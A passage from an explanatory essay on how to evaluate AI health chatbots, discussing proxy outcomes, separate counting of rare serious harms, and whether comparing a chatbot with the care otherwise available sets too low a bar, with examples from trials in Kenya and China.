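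Measuring whether people take the correct action is a reasonable compromise when other research has already linked that action to the outcome. Fast treatment limits the damage from a stroke, so an AI that gets more stroke patients to hospital quickly is almost certainly helping them, even if the trial is too small to detect a fall in deaths. A saver who moves from an expensive fund to a cheap one with similar holdings will almost certainly end up with more money, so researchers don't need to wait 30 years to check. The link is much weaker for more complete notes or a diagnosis that doesn't change the treatment.

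*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that studies of trust in chatbots for self-diagnosis relied mostly on what people said they intended to do, so researchers still have to observe what people do. Cotte and colleagues did this for an older kind of tool, looking at the care patients sought after using an AI symptom checker. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, reports that patients used health services more appropriately afterwards.

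Serious harms should be counted separately, because average outcomes can improve even when AI advice causes a few deaths. In the Kenya trial, reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions to the AI. But the confidence interval for those events ranges from a 70% reduction in the odds to almost a doubling, so the trial can't rule out a substantial increase in rare harms.

### Is the available alternative too low a bar?

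A chatbot that beats a web search may still give bad advice. Judging it only against what people would otherwise get could mean that people who can afford doctors get doctors, while everyone else gets an AI that no one in a rich suburb would accept as a replacement. Governments might also feel less pressure to train and pay medical staff. On this view, lacking a doctor is an injustice, and the test wrongly treats it as a reason to accept a lower standard.

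But withholding the chatbot doesn't provide a doctor. In the example at the start of this section, if none of the 1,000 people would have seen a doctor anyway, the chatbot helps 150 more of them act correctly, and a ban would take away that benefit. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, and no decision about AI will close that gap soon. The Kenyan tool cost about four cents per patient, so the money saved by giving it up would pay for very few extra staff.

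Both sides have a point, because whether a patient should use an AI today is a separate question from whether a health system is good enough. Someone with no other source of advice can reasonably use a chatbot that is right 65% of the time, but that doesn't entitle their government to claim that they now have adequate care.

The reply is weaker where the alternative could be improved. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in poorer countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had already reached the health system. Without AI, these patients would get poor care rather than none, and supervision or training might improve that care more than an AI would. A fair trial would compare the AI with supervision or training that costs the same.

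The care people would otherwise get is also hardest to measure where it is worst. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, tested a chatbot with 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces. They wanted a control group that received ordinary care, but there were too few doctors, and the available doctors did not want to record their consultations. Instead, they compared the chatbot with and without short training videos. The videos improved people's understanding of their health needs, but the trial did not test whether the chatbot was better than the care already available.

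Even a well-measured alternative can change once an AI is available. If a clinic cuts its opening hours because patients now have a chatbot, a later comparison with the reduced service will make the chatbot look better, even though patients are worse off. Evaluators should therefore record what care people could get before the AI was introduced, and keep using that as the baseline.
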